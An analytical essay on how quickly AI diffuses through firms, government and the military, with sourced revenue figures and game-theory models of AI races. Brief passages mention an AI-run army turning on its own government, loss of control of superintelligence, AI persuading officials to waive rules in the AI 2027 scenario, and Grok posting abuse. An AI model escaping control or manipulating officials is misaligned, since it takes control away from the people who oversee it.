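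Byrnes complains that economists tend to treat AGI as capital, like a machine tool, when in most respects it would be closer to labour. Cowen thinks AI is some of each. He compares it to "Star Trek technology" that has fallen into the backyard, which people must work out how to combine with everything else they do. In his view, even a very capable AI would have to fit in with colleagues, customers and rules that nobody designed for it.

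The comparison with immigrants is weakest when many AI workers arrive at once. One engineer who joins a firm of a thousand people has managers to give her work and colleagues to check it. If a million AI workers became available on the same day, the firm could use only as many as its staff could direct, which would be five thousand if each employee could supervise five. AIs that could supervise one another would remove this limit, but that would take a further advance in capability.

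Byrnes answers the worry that so many workers would run out of things to do by pointing out that an economy has no fixed stock of jobs. Humanity grew from a few thousand people to eight billion, and the larger population found more to do because it also started more businesses and bought more goods. AGIs could found companies too, without waiting for existing ones to hire them. This is a good argument against a permanent ceiling on useful work, but a weaker one that the economy could absorb AGIs quickly, since the human population grew over many thousands of years and customers, suppliers and courts had time to adjust.

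### Amodei's two exponentials

When Patel put the charge of "cope" to him, Amodei rejected both the idea that AI will take forever to spread and the idea that it will change everything overnight. He described one fast exponential in what the models can do and another, which follows from it, in their spread through the economy. He thinks this spread will be faster than that of any previous technology but still limited.

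He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. A developer can set it up and start using it right away, but he said enthusiasts and young start-ups still adopt a new product many months before a large food company does. The large company has to put the product through legal and security reviews, and its executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and plan how to get it to 3,000 developers.

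This is better evidence of delay than a low adoption figure, because the start-up and the large company can buy the same product on the same day. If one starts months later, a difference in the model can't be the reason. The product might still suit them differently, because a start-up's code is often new and small, while a large company may have decades of tangled software in which a model makes more mistakes. Amodei said there was no reason for a developer at a large company to wait longer than one at a start-up, but he didn't compare how well the tool worked for each.

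He also said that big companies were adopting Claude Code faster than they had adopted Anthropic's ordinary API, the service through which programmers connect their own software to a model, and that some had taken shortcuts in their purchasing process because the tool was so productive. So the delay depends partly on how good the product is, much as farmers switched to hybrid corn sooner where it raised their yields the most. Slow uptake is therefore hard to divide neatly into a part due to weak models and a part due to slow customers, because a better model reduces both.

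Amodei accepted some of Patel's case. He said he didn't believe "we're basically at AGI", and that deployment was held back partly because models were not yet reliable enough at operating a computer through its screen. He recalled scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, rising from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a little over a year. Patel granted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown. They still disagreed about what would follow the arrival of what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei thought AI companies might take one or two years after that to earn trillions of dollars. He allowed for up to five years, but was sceptical it would take that long.

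Amodei has a commercial interest in much of this. His company benefits if customers and investors believe that far better models are coming soon, and if they blame modest sales on slow purchasing departments rather than the product. His accounts of customers' behavior come from his own sales conversations, and nobody outside the company can check them, so they deserve less weight than an independent measurement.

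Amodei's spending decisions are more persuasive, because a mistake would cost him money. Anthropic has to commit to data centres a year or two before it uses them. Amodei told Patel that if revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would go from $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $100 billion by the end of the year and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if he bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion came in, the company would go bankrupt, so he buys less than the trend would justify. He said he was fairly confident about when the technology would arrive but much less sure how soon revenue would follow. Patel suspected that such caution fits more moderate expectations of the technology itself, and the purchases alone can't rule that out.

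### Revenue as a measure of the gap

Patel wrote in December 2025 that the laboratories earned ten thousand times less than human-level AI would. He attributed the gap to the models' limited abilities. In the interview he put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year, without giving a source. One ten-thousandth of $50 trillion is $5 billion, and the two best-known laboratories were already earning several times that.

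OpenAI's chief financial officer said that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Amodei put Anthropic's at $9 billion to $10 billion. These figures are unaudited run rates, which project recent sales over a full year.

The latest figures for 2026 are less certain. Axios relied on unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), and Reuters on a single unnamed source for the end-of-July figure in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026).

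| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together | $50 trillion in wages is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion (company's figure, unaudited) | $9–10 billion (company's figure, unaudited) | About $30 billion | About 1,700 |
| July to September 2026 | Near $70 billion (unnamed sources) | Over $65 billion (one unnamed source) | About $135 billion | About 370 |

The gap was therefore about 3.2 orders of magnitude at the end of 2025 and about 2.6 by the autumn of 2026. The OpenAI figure is the more doubtful of the two, since The Business Times had reported a run rate of just over $40 billion only weeks earlier (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, August 2026). Using $40 billion instead of $70 billion would make the factor about 480, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. Including other AI companies' revenue would narrow the gap slightly.

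Wages of $50 trillion are also too high a benchmark. They include the pay of nurses, builders and drivers, whose work a language model can't do from a server. And AI companies would not collect the full wage for the work they took over. If an AI did a $100 task for $10, its maker would receive a tenth of the wage. Patel expects competition among the laboratories to remain fierce, which should keep prices down. If human-level AI would bring in $5 trillion a year, consistent with his "trillions", the factor was about 170 at the end of 2025 and about 37 by the autumn of 2026.

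If the Reuters figure is right, Anthropic's revenue rose about six and a half times between the start of January and the end of July. At its earlier pace of tenfold a year, it would have risen almost fourfold, and Amodei guessed in February that this pace would slow somewhat during the year. Patel also seems to have expected less. He had predicted that models would start to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress in continual learning, but two companies may have passed $100 billion four years before then.

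### Why growth fits both views

Patel can explain this growth by saying that the models improved and customers paid for the improvement. Amodei can say that customers were also catching up with what earlier models could do. A simple calculation shows why the growth rate can't settle the matter. Suppose that the work AI could profitably do grows tenfold every year, and that firms take up each improvement L years late. Revenue is then lower than it could be by a factor of

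10^L

When potential revenue grows tenfold a year, a six-month delay leaves actual revenue at about a third of its potential, and a one-year delay leaves it at a tenth. Actual revenue still grows tenfold a year in both cases, because moving an exponential curve to a later date doesn't change its growth rate. The delay affects only the level of revenue, and estimating the delay from that level requires knowing how much work the models could already do, which is the point in dispute.

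In this calculation, a delay of about 2.6 years could alone account for a 370-fold gap, but only if models had been able to do all the world's paid work since early 2024, which nobody in this debate believes. Weak models must therefore explain a large part of the gap. It remains unclear whether slow adoption explains a further factor of two or ten.

Limited supply also makes revenue harder to interpret. Amodei said that by ordering computing cautiously, he accepted some risk that demand would exceed what Anthropic could serve. If that happens, revenue will for a time reflect how many data centres the company has, rather than how good its models are or how much customers want them.

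### Observations that would separate them

When AI can do a whole job, spending should jump to trillions of dollars almost at once on Patel's view, while Amodei still expects revenue to grow by between three and ten times a year. Starting from $135 billion, revenue would reach $5 trillion in about 3.3 years if it tripled every year, and in about 1.6 years if it grew tenfold.

Workplaces where the usual obstacles are already gone provide evidence sooner. Suppose a trial at a firm shows that a model does a task well, and the employees have accounts, permission and access to the right files. If most of them still do the task by hand six months later, the model's limitations can't be the main reason. If they try the model but go back to working by hand because its output needs too much correction, Patel's explanation is better. Surveys that count users don't usually distinguish these cases.

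Patel's attempt to have a model pick clips is a small example that supports his view. He was eager and needed nobody's approval, but he still hired people. Use of ChatGPT's thinking models jumped after GPT-5 removed the need to select one, which is evidence against his view. But GPT-5 was also a new model, so some of the rise may have come from its better abilities.

A cleaner test would track how customers with full access use a single, unchanged model. If they are still finding more work for it a year after its release, they were slow to use what it could do from the start. If their use levels off within weeks and rises again only when a better model comes out, the model was the limit. This test is hard to run because AI companies replace their models every few months, and few customers stay with an old one long enough.

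## The view that a few fast adopters are enough

The purchasing delays Amodei described occur at large, cautious companies. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his colleagues argue that such companies have little influence on how fast AI changes the world. They think Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative users, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. They concede that some users will lag, just as some government archives still haven't moved to computers, but they think such an archive matters less than the politician several levels above it who won office by being good at Twitter.

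The first adopter can adopt long before the average one. Suppose each of a hundred firms has the same small chance of adopting in any week, and the average wait is ten years. Half will still be waiting after about seven years, yet the first will typically adopt within a couple of months. A survey of all hundred would show slow diffusion, and Alexander and his colleagues could accept that result without changing their forecast.

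The effect of the first firm to adopt AI depends on what it can do alone. A laboratory that automates its own research doesn't need other laboratories to follow, but a drug company with a brilliant AI chemist would still face the human bottlenecks Cowen described.

### How chatbots get past institutions

Alexander and his co-authors think Narayanan and Kapoor's examples come from an earlier kind of AI. A sepsis predictor sold in the 2010s was a specialized model. A hospital that wanted it held long meetings, paid millions of dollars, hired technicians to connect it to its systems and sent its doctors to training. A doctor can now type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what she has missed, and nobody at the hospital has to approve this or even know about it. Alexander, who is a doctor, says he and a growing number of his medical colleagues do this regularly.

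The group attributes this to how general and humanlike the technology is. A lawyer can consult a chatbot much as she would a paralegal, without installing anything or learning statistics. Some of the supporting numbers are weaker than they look. The AI Futures Project post cites a figure of 76% for doctors using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, from a study that, as a reader pointed out in a comment, sampled only doctors who already used language models.

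The group also doubts that fear of mistakes holds people back as much as Narayanan and Kapoor think. Its example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an untested update in 2025. X took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it returned. The episode is good evidence that casual users forgive a lot, but we can't infer much from it about hospitals or banks, where somebody is liable for a wrong answer.

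### Laboratories, government and the military

Most of the group's argument rests on three adopters. AI laboratories face little regulation, know the technology better than anybody and already use their own latest models. They can also use a model before anyone outside knows it exists.

Government matters because it writes many of the rules that slow everyone else. If politicians and their staff take advice from AI, that advice can affect how they regulate it, and looser rules allow more use. The military matters because Alexander and his colleagues expect any arms race to centre on it. The military also depends on models from civilian companies, which gives the government a reason not to restrain them. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their essay because it involves classified capabilities, so their forecast does not cover it.

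In this view, superintelligence would remove whatever barriers remain. The laboratories would build it first and then use it to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group admits that industry has more barriers than office work, particularly where AI needs robots and refitted factories, but it expects AI to help with both the engineering and the paperwork.

### Adoption in the AI 2027 scenario

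In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) imagined month by month how this might happen. They chose 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. The scenario follows a fictional laboratory, OpenBrain, and has two endings. The table uses the one in which the race with China continues.

| Date in the scenario | Who takes up the AI | What still slows it |
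|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to mid-2027 | OpenBrain, for its own research | Computing power for experiments |
| Late 2026 | The Defense Department | Bureaucracy and procurement |
| July 2027 | Businesses and the public, with a cheaper and weaker model | OpenBrain keeps its best model to itself |
| December 2027 | Cabinet officials, powerful members of Congress and military leaders | Access is expensive and restricted |
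| 2028 | The general public, the armed forces and new industrial zones | Drug approval; the time it takes to build factories |

The wider economy plays little part in the capability takeoff. By the time OpenBrain releases the cheaper model, its AI systems are already making most of its research progress.

In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones. Inside them the government waives red tape and the AI plans production. Investors put in trillions of dollars. The AI uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to direct human workers as they build factories, which make robots that help build better factories. Most of the new capacity goes into making more capacity. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

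Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it were self-sufficient, and faster than that because it can trade with everyone else. The present world economy takes about twenty years to double. One of their reference points is a modern car factory, which they estimate produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This comparison makes the estimate look more plausible than it should, because a car factory assembles parts made in other factories and doesn't produce more car factories. They consider the one-year figure very uncertain and think doubling could be much faster, since some plants and insects double in weeks.

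The doubling time makes a large difference. A robot economy that started at 1% of the size of the existing economy would need about 6.6 doublings to match it, if the existing economy did not grow. That would take less than seven years at one year per doubling, but about 33 years at five years per doubling, roughly as long as American factories took to electrify.

### Use in civilian government

Alexander and his colleagues cite a survey in which 51% of government employees reported using AI daily or several times a week. This figure doesn't distinguish employees who draft emails with AI from those who let it decide benefits claims.

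Their more striking example is the tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025. The rates seemed to make no economic sense, but they matched what four popular AI models recommended when people asked how to calculate a tariff policy. The government denied using AI and wouldn't say who had done the calculation. A hurried official could have come up with the simple formula without AI, so the episode is evidence only that AI plausibly influenced the policy.

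In July, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI, the maker of Grok, had joined the General Services Administration's purchasing schedule, which allowed every federal office to buy its products. This does not show how many offices did.

### Contracts and use at the Pentagon

The AI Futures Project pointed to $800 million in Defense Department contracts as a sign that the military was moving faster than in its scenario, where such deals came in late 2026. The department signed with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. According to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025), each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, and the total would reach $800 million only if the department took up every option. Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, says the contracts run for two years. The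 maximum would then be $400 million a year, about 0.04% of an annual budget of roughly $1 trillion. The contracts were for developing "agentic" workflows, in which software takes actions as well as suggesting them, but the department did not specify the mission areas.

Everyday use came through a separate platform, GenAI.mil, which opened with a version of Google's Gemini in December 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared. A Pentagon task force had spent almost eighteen months of that time studying generative AI. Use then grew very fast. According to Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, it had 80,000 AI users in December, and 1.5 million personnel were using the platform by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August, the department counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million (Fortune, 2026).

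If all 3 million people will eventually use the platform, the December and June counts imply a growth coefficient r of about 7 a year, compared with about 1 for hybrid corn in Iowa. But the same curve predicts that the platform would have had about 2.5 million users by the end of August, more than it actually had. Either well under 3 million people will eventually use it, or the remaining staff are slower to start.

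The low early numbers don't fit the claim that chatbots bypass institutions. Michael blamed them on confusion about where to find the tool and what staff could use it for, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Use rose after the department clarified the rules. The Navy also made GenAI.mil its mandated platform, and the Air Force began retiring its own system, NIPRGPT, in favour of it, DefenseScoop reported. Official approval mattered a great deal, but once senior officials wanted the change, more than a million people started using the tool within months. That supports the AI Futures Project's view of how fast adoption can happen, but not its account of how it happens.

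The number of prompts per user is much less impressive. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts in May 2026. That is about 44 prompts per user in roughly five months, or two a week, though recent users had had less time to send them. The Next Web describes the 1.5 million people in June as "daily users", which is hard to believe because the platform had averaged fewer than 400,000 prompts a day up to May.

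DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that staff had built 100,000 agents on the platform, but that figure counts an abandoned agent the same as one that runs every day. Fortune (2026) noted in June that it was still unclear whether the work was any good.

New products also took time to reach users. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the service on 9 February, but military staff didn't get access to ChatGPT until the end of August, nearly seven months later. In February OpenAI also described GenAI.mil as "used by 3 million" personnel, but that was the size of the workforce and more than twice the number of users in May.

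The department presents GenAI.mil as a way to reduce drudge work, and none of these counts is evidence that commanders have handed decisions to AI. Breaking Defense reported in 2025 that the military severely restricted, but did not ban, projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorization.

### Advice without authority

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that many professionals use AI in risky fields, but they distinguish consulting it from handing it a decision. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions to AI. They think asking a chatbot to check a diagnosis is reasonable, since even unreliable AI can catch errors. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's post argued that the relevant measure for safety is how long it takes for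 real-world processes to come under an AI agent's control. The reader still has to sign some documents in pen and fax them to people who started using email four decades ago.

Alexander and his colleagues can reply that an AI's advice may change the world even if no one formally gives it power. They note that a single session with a chatbot could have supplied the tariff rates. They also note that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. In *AI 2027*, the AI still needs permission for high-level decisions in 2028, but officials almost always accept its recommendations.

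This reply works best where one person's decision takes effect at once, as a president's tariff order can. It works less well for a project such as a power line, which may need consent from several agencies and landowners. If one of them distrusts the AI's advice, the project is delayed.

### Who waives the rules

In *AI 2027*, governments waive permits. Construction would still take time, since a factory needs steel, machinery and a site with power even without a permit. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite the Second World War, when the United States converted car factories to make planes and tanks, and expect superintelligent managers to do this faster. The precedent is good evidence about converting existing factories, but it is less helpful for the later stages of the scenario, in which the robots must build their own mines and power supply.

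The scenario's treatment of medicine casts doubt on the idea that superintelligence would remove red tape. In 2028 the AI is a trusted adviser to most senior officials, yet new drugs still go through the FDA at a speed that is "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow)". The same government has waived the rules for weapons factories, because officials fear losing to China more than they fear delays to new drugs. Superintelligence therefore removes a barrier when the people with the power to remove it have a strong enough motive. However good its advice, an official has to sign the waiver, and sometimes a legislature has to change the law.

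Kokotajlo and colleagues would answer that a superintelligence would be far better than any human at persuading officials. They describe the AI's methods as ordinary lobbying, and they think their story would make sense even if the AI were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist. That level of skill seems too low to explain the industrial part of the story. Companies already employ plenty of lobbyists and still wait years for permits, so the zones depend on either much greater persuasive skill or the pressure of an arms race.

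### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. It grew out of a workshop that July, where participants looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and found none.

Both camps expect AI to spread through the economy fairly gradually until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks as they become convinced that the systems are reliable and build the workflows to use them. Both camps also think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side agrees "only barely". They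 think the world at the start of that year will probably look much as it did in 2025.

The joint statement considerably narrows the argument from fast adopters. Much of the AI Futures Project's earlier post is about how quickly doctors, lawyers and officials took up chatbots, but under the joint statement, such uptake is compatible with gradual economic change. The few fast adopters become decisive only around the time strong AGI arrives. The *AI 2027* side adds in a footnote that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before then.

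Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all and their view would have failed. They doubt this will happen because they think strong AGI, like self-driving cars, will need a slow feedback loop with the real world. Kokotajlo and his colleagues instead expect it to come from automated research inside the laboratories.

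Both camps regard the diffusion of AI products as generally good, partly because people learn the technology's strengths and weaknesses by using it. They also agree that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems, including government decision-making. The officials in *AI 2027* disregard that recommendation under pressure from China. The two camps' agreement about strong AGI covers only a system that has been both developed and deployed, and they did not say how soon deployment would follow development.

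## The argument that no one could afford to refuse superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, officials leave more and more decisions to AI because they fear what China will do if they hesitate. The general argument is that superintelligence would give its users such a large advantage that going without it would mean defeat or bankruptcy, so firms and governments would push past the obstacles that slow other technologies. The forty-year spread of electric motors would then be a poor guide, because a country without superintelligence might lose its independence, while a factory owner who kept his steam engine risked only some of his profits.

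### Who makes the argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply this argument to firms. They think AI agents that can replace workers entirely are bound to appear, because tools that merely assist people could never be as useful. In their view, the only choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for somebody else to start it. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate the whole economy, so they gain if customers and investors agree with them. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this determinism and argues that people can still influence which technologies arrive first.

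The version about countries is better known. According to *Please don't win the AI race*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the leading American laboratories and the Trump administration believe that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate almost every field, and that losing the race would give Beijing control of the world order.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used the same reasoning against a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts the think tank's reply that a pause by America alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The think tank pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced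 a plan for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

Amodei gave Patel a more cautious version of this argument in their February interview. He expects one or more critical moments, or a critical window, when AI gives a large national-security advantage to the country or coalition that reaches that point first. His example was a cyber capability that exposes every computer system unless the other side has an equally good defence. But he added that the other side is always catching up, and he wants the lead mainly so that democracies are in a stronger position when countries negotiate the rules.

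### What has to be true

The argument needs five premises:

1. Superintelligence gives those who adopt it a very large advantage.
2. Those who go without it suffer extreme losses.
3. Rivals see this in time to act.
4. They are able to adopt it quickly.
5. No agreement to hold back would last.

A technology can give its adopter a large advantage without causing an extreme loss for everyone else. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. A late adopter of such a technology misses some benefits for a while. The race argument works only if the early adopter's gain comes partly at the late adopter's expense, or puts the early adopter permanently out of reach. Someone who thinks AI is no more important than electricity therefore has little reason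 to worry about China winning.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, explains how a small lead might become permanent. A leader could buy rare minerals and the best sites for power stations, build solar farms at sea or in space, file huge numbers of patents and influence regulations in its favour. Some of these measures would work only as long as others respected them, since a patent gives little protection in a country whose courts ignore it.

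The essay's other mechanism, which doesn't depend on anyone's consent, is that if growth keeps speeding up, a lead of fixed length becomes proportionally larger, even when both sides follow the same path. An economy six months behind another is less than 2% smaller at the world economy's present doubling time of about twenty years, but it would be 29% smaller if output doubled every year and 75% smaller if output doubled every three months. This is the best reason to expect that people would stop tolerating the usual delays, because a six-month purchasing review that matters little today could become ruinous. However, delay becomes that harmful only once somebody has adopted AI widely enough to grow that fast. The mechanism can hurry the followers, but it can't explain why the leader's own factories and ministries would change so quickly.

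For the argument to hold, rivals also have to recognize superintelligence when someone builds it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people won't necessarily know whether somebody has built AGI, even afterwards. A finance minister who hears that a new system is superintelligent may reasonably wait to see what it does for others.

Advocates often take the last premise for granted. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, they sometimes argue that racing is worthwhile even if it provokes China to race too. More often, they claim that China would race whatever America did.

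### A race to build and a race to adopt

Most formal models describe a race among laboratories or countries to build superintelligence first. The claim that nobody could refuse it is about a race among armies, ministries and firms to adopt it once somebody has built it. A country that wins the first race will not necessarily win the second.

Only a few players can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues justify modelling just two countries by citing the concentration of computing power and talent. Adoption involves thousands of organisations, most of which have no say in whether the system is built. They also need someone willing to supply it. The laboratory in *AI 2027* keeps its best model to itself for months, and Amodei suggested to Patel that democracies might sell authoritarian countries AI-designed cures but not chips or data centres.

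A government that wants superintelligence and can't get it may attack those who have it. As *Please don't win the AI race* points out, an American superintelligence could threaten China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike, which would give China a reason to act before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a more general objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states put their survival first. Under those same assumptions, they argue, a race raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the system. Extreme stakes may therefore lead states to sabotage or war instead of quick adoption.

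### A two-player game

A simple game shows what must be true for the argument to hold. Two rivals each choose whether to adopt superintelligence or hold back, without first seeing the other's choice. The numbers are invented payoffs to the player choosing the row, and the game is symmetric.

| | Rival holds back | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Adopt | 5 | −2 |

If the rival holds back, adopting brings 5 instead of 0. If the rival adopts, adopting limits the loss to 2 instead of 10. Adopting is better in both cases, so both players adopt and get −2 each, when both could have had 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes to advocates of racing the view that the race has this structure, and then disputes it.

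So far the game assumes that superintelligence is safe for whoever adopts it. Suppose instead that each adopter runs a risk, such as an AI-run army turning on its own government, and that this risk is as bad as a sure loss of 6. Adopting alone then yields −1, and adopting together yields −8. A player who expects the rival to hold back now prefers to hold back too, while one who expects the rival to adopt still prefers to adopt. It is therefore stable for both to hold back or for both to adopt, and which outcome occurs depends on trust. With these numbers, a player should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

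If the private risk rises to 9, a side that adopts alone gets −4. If both adopt, each gets −11, which is worse than the −10 from holding back alone. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does, so neither side needs to trust the other.

### When the danger falls on everyone

Loss of control, the disaster people most often associate with superintelligence, would also harm countries that had not adopted it. The last row of the table therefore shows a shared risk of 9, which falls on both players if either adopts and is counted only once if both do. Both players still get 0 if they both hold back.

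| Version | Adopt alone | Hold back alone | Both adopt | Best choice if rival holds back | Best choice if rival adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 5 | −10 | −2 | Adopt | Adopt |
| Risk of 6 to each adopter | −1 | −10 | −8 | Hold back | Adopt |
| Risk of 9 to each adopter | −4 | −10 | −11 | Hold back | Hold back |
| Shared risk of 9 | −4 | −19 | −11 | Hold back | Adopt |

With a private risk of 9, no player adopts. With a shared risk of 9, mutual restraint is stable, but a player who expects the rival to adopt still adopts, because holding back no longer protects it from the disaster. Raising the shared risk to 90 or 900 doesn't change this, because adopting is always better by 8 when the rival adopts.

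Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect and builds a more elaborate model around it. The catastrophe appears in the payoffs from both deploying and waiting, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe wouldn't deter the race and would only widen the "suicide region", the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings.

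The conclusion is too strong for a player who doesn't yet know what its rival will do. Call the shared risk R. For any R above 5, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is greater than

8 / (R + 3)

The trust that restraint requires is two-thirds at a risk of 9, a third at 21, and a tenth at 77, so a larger catastrophe reduces it, but never to zero. Tan contrasts the cancellation effect with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can be stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their players decide before a race has started, whereas Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent accelerates by default.

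The cancellation also depends on a second adopter adding no danger. If each adopter added 9 to the risk everyone faces, joining in would yield −20 and holding back −19, so holding back would again be the better choice. One system that escapes control might be enough to end everything, and then a second would make little difference. But if the danger comes from accidents, a second country with AI-run weapons could make them considerably more likely.

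So the claim that rivals would adopt regardless holds without further conditions only when adopting is fairly safe. In this game the threshold is a shared risk of 5, which equals the gain from adopting alone. Above that threshold, a player whose adoption would endanger everyone adopts only if it thinks the rival is likely enough to adopt. At a shared risk of 9, that means a probability of more than one in three. Above the threshold, the argument therefore depends on the premise that no agreement to hold back would last.

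Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. One makes an unsafe developer liable for the damage, and the other shares the prize. Sharing could work in the original game if, for example, a sole adopter had to transfer 9 to the other player. Adopting alone would then bring −4 and holding back alone −1, so both would hold back even without any risk of disaster. The weakness is enforcement, since a country with a decisive military advantage could refuse to make the transfer.

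### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race that researchers still use as a starting point. No team in the model can choose to stay out of the race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

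A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Cutting safety slightly, by an amount ε, raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to another team is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, at

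s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lead to less safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
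| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving the enmity makes a large difference. Knowing where rivals stand makes things worse in every row, because it gives a team that is behind a reason to gamble and a leader with a close rival a reason to skimp on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues show how dangerous a race could become once everyone has entered it. Their model assumes that nobody would refuse to enter, so it can't support that claim. It also covers only the race to build the AI, and the winner collects the whole benefit as soon as the AI works, with no delay while an army or an economy adopts it.

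### Trust and information

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each country can race or pause, and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. When the two countries are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe, both race. When they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. In between, as in the game with a private risk of 6, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In a fourth case, the leader pauses for safety and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, since neither side can be confident of winning.

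The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition. Its result also depends on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be. It cites open letters and opinion polls as signs that fear of a catastrophe is growing, but public worry doesn't show that heads of government are worried too.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model two firms that can observe and respond to each other, and that keep developing a technology until each decides to stop for good. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, the race always ends by a definite point. If detection is slow enough, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Low trust can have the same effect,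 when each firm thinks the other may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. Faster detection isn't always better, though, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

Information therefore has opposite effects in the two models. Teams cut safety when they know how capable a rival is, but find it easier to stop when they know a rival has stopped. If an inspector could confirm a pause without revealing how advanced the paused system was, teams would get only the information that helps them stop.

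In a later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms resume development after stopping. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and danger arises only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies, in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. The firms hold back to protect their own profits, with no government involved. But restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide a new system until they release it, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the others react.

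Mutual restraint looks more achievable in these models than in the simple game, mainly because each player can change its mind after seeing what the other is doing. But there are more than two real competitors, and a government's use of AI inside its own ministries may be harder to observe than a data centre.

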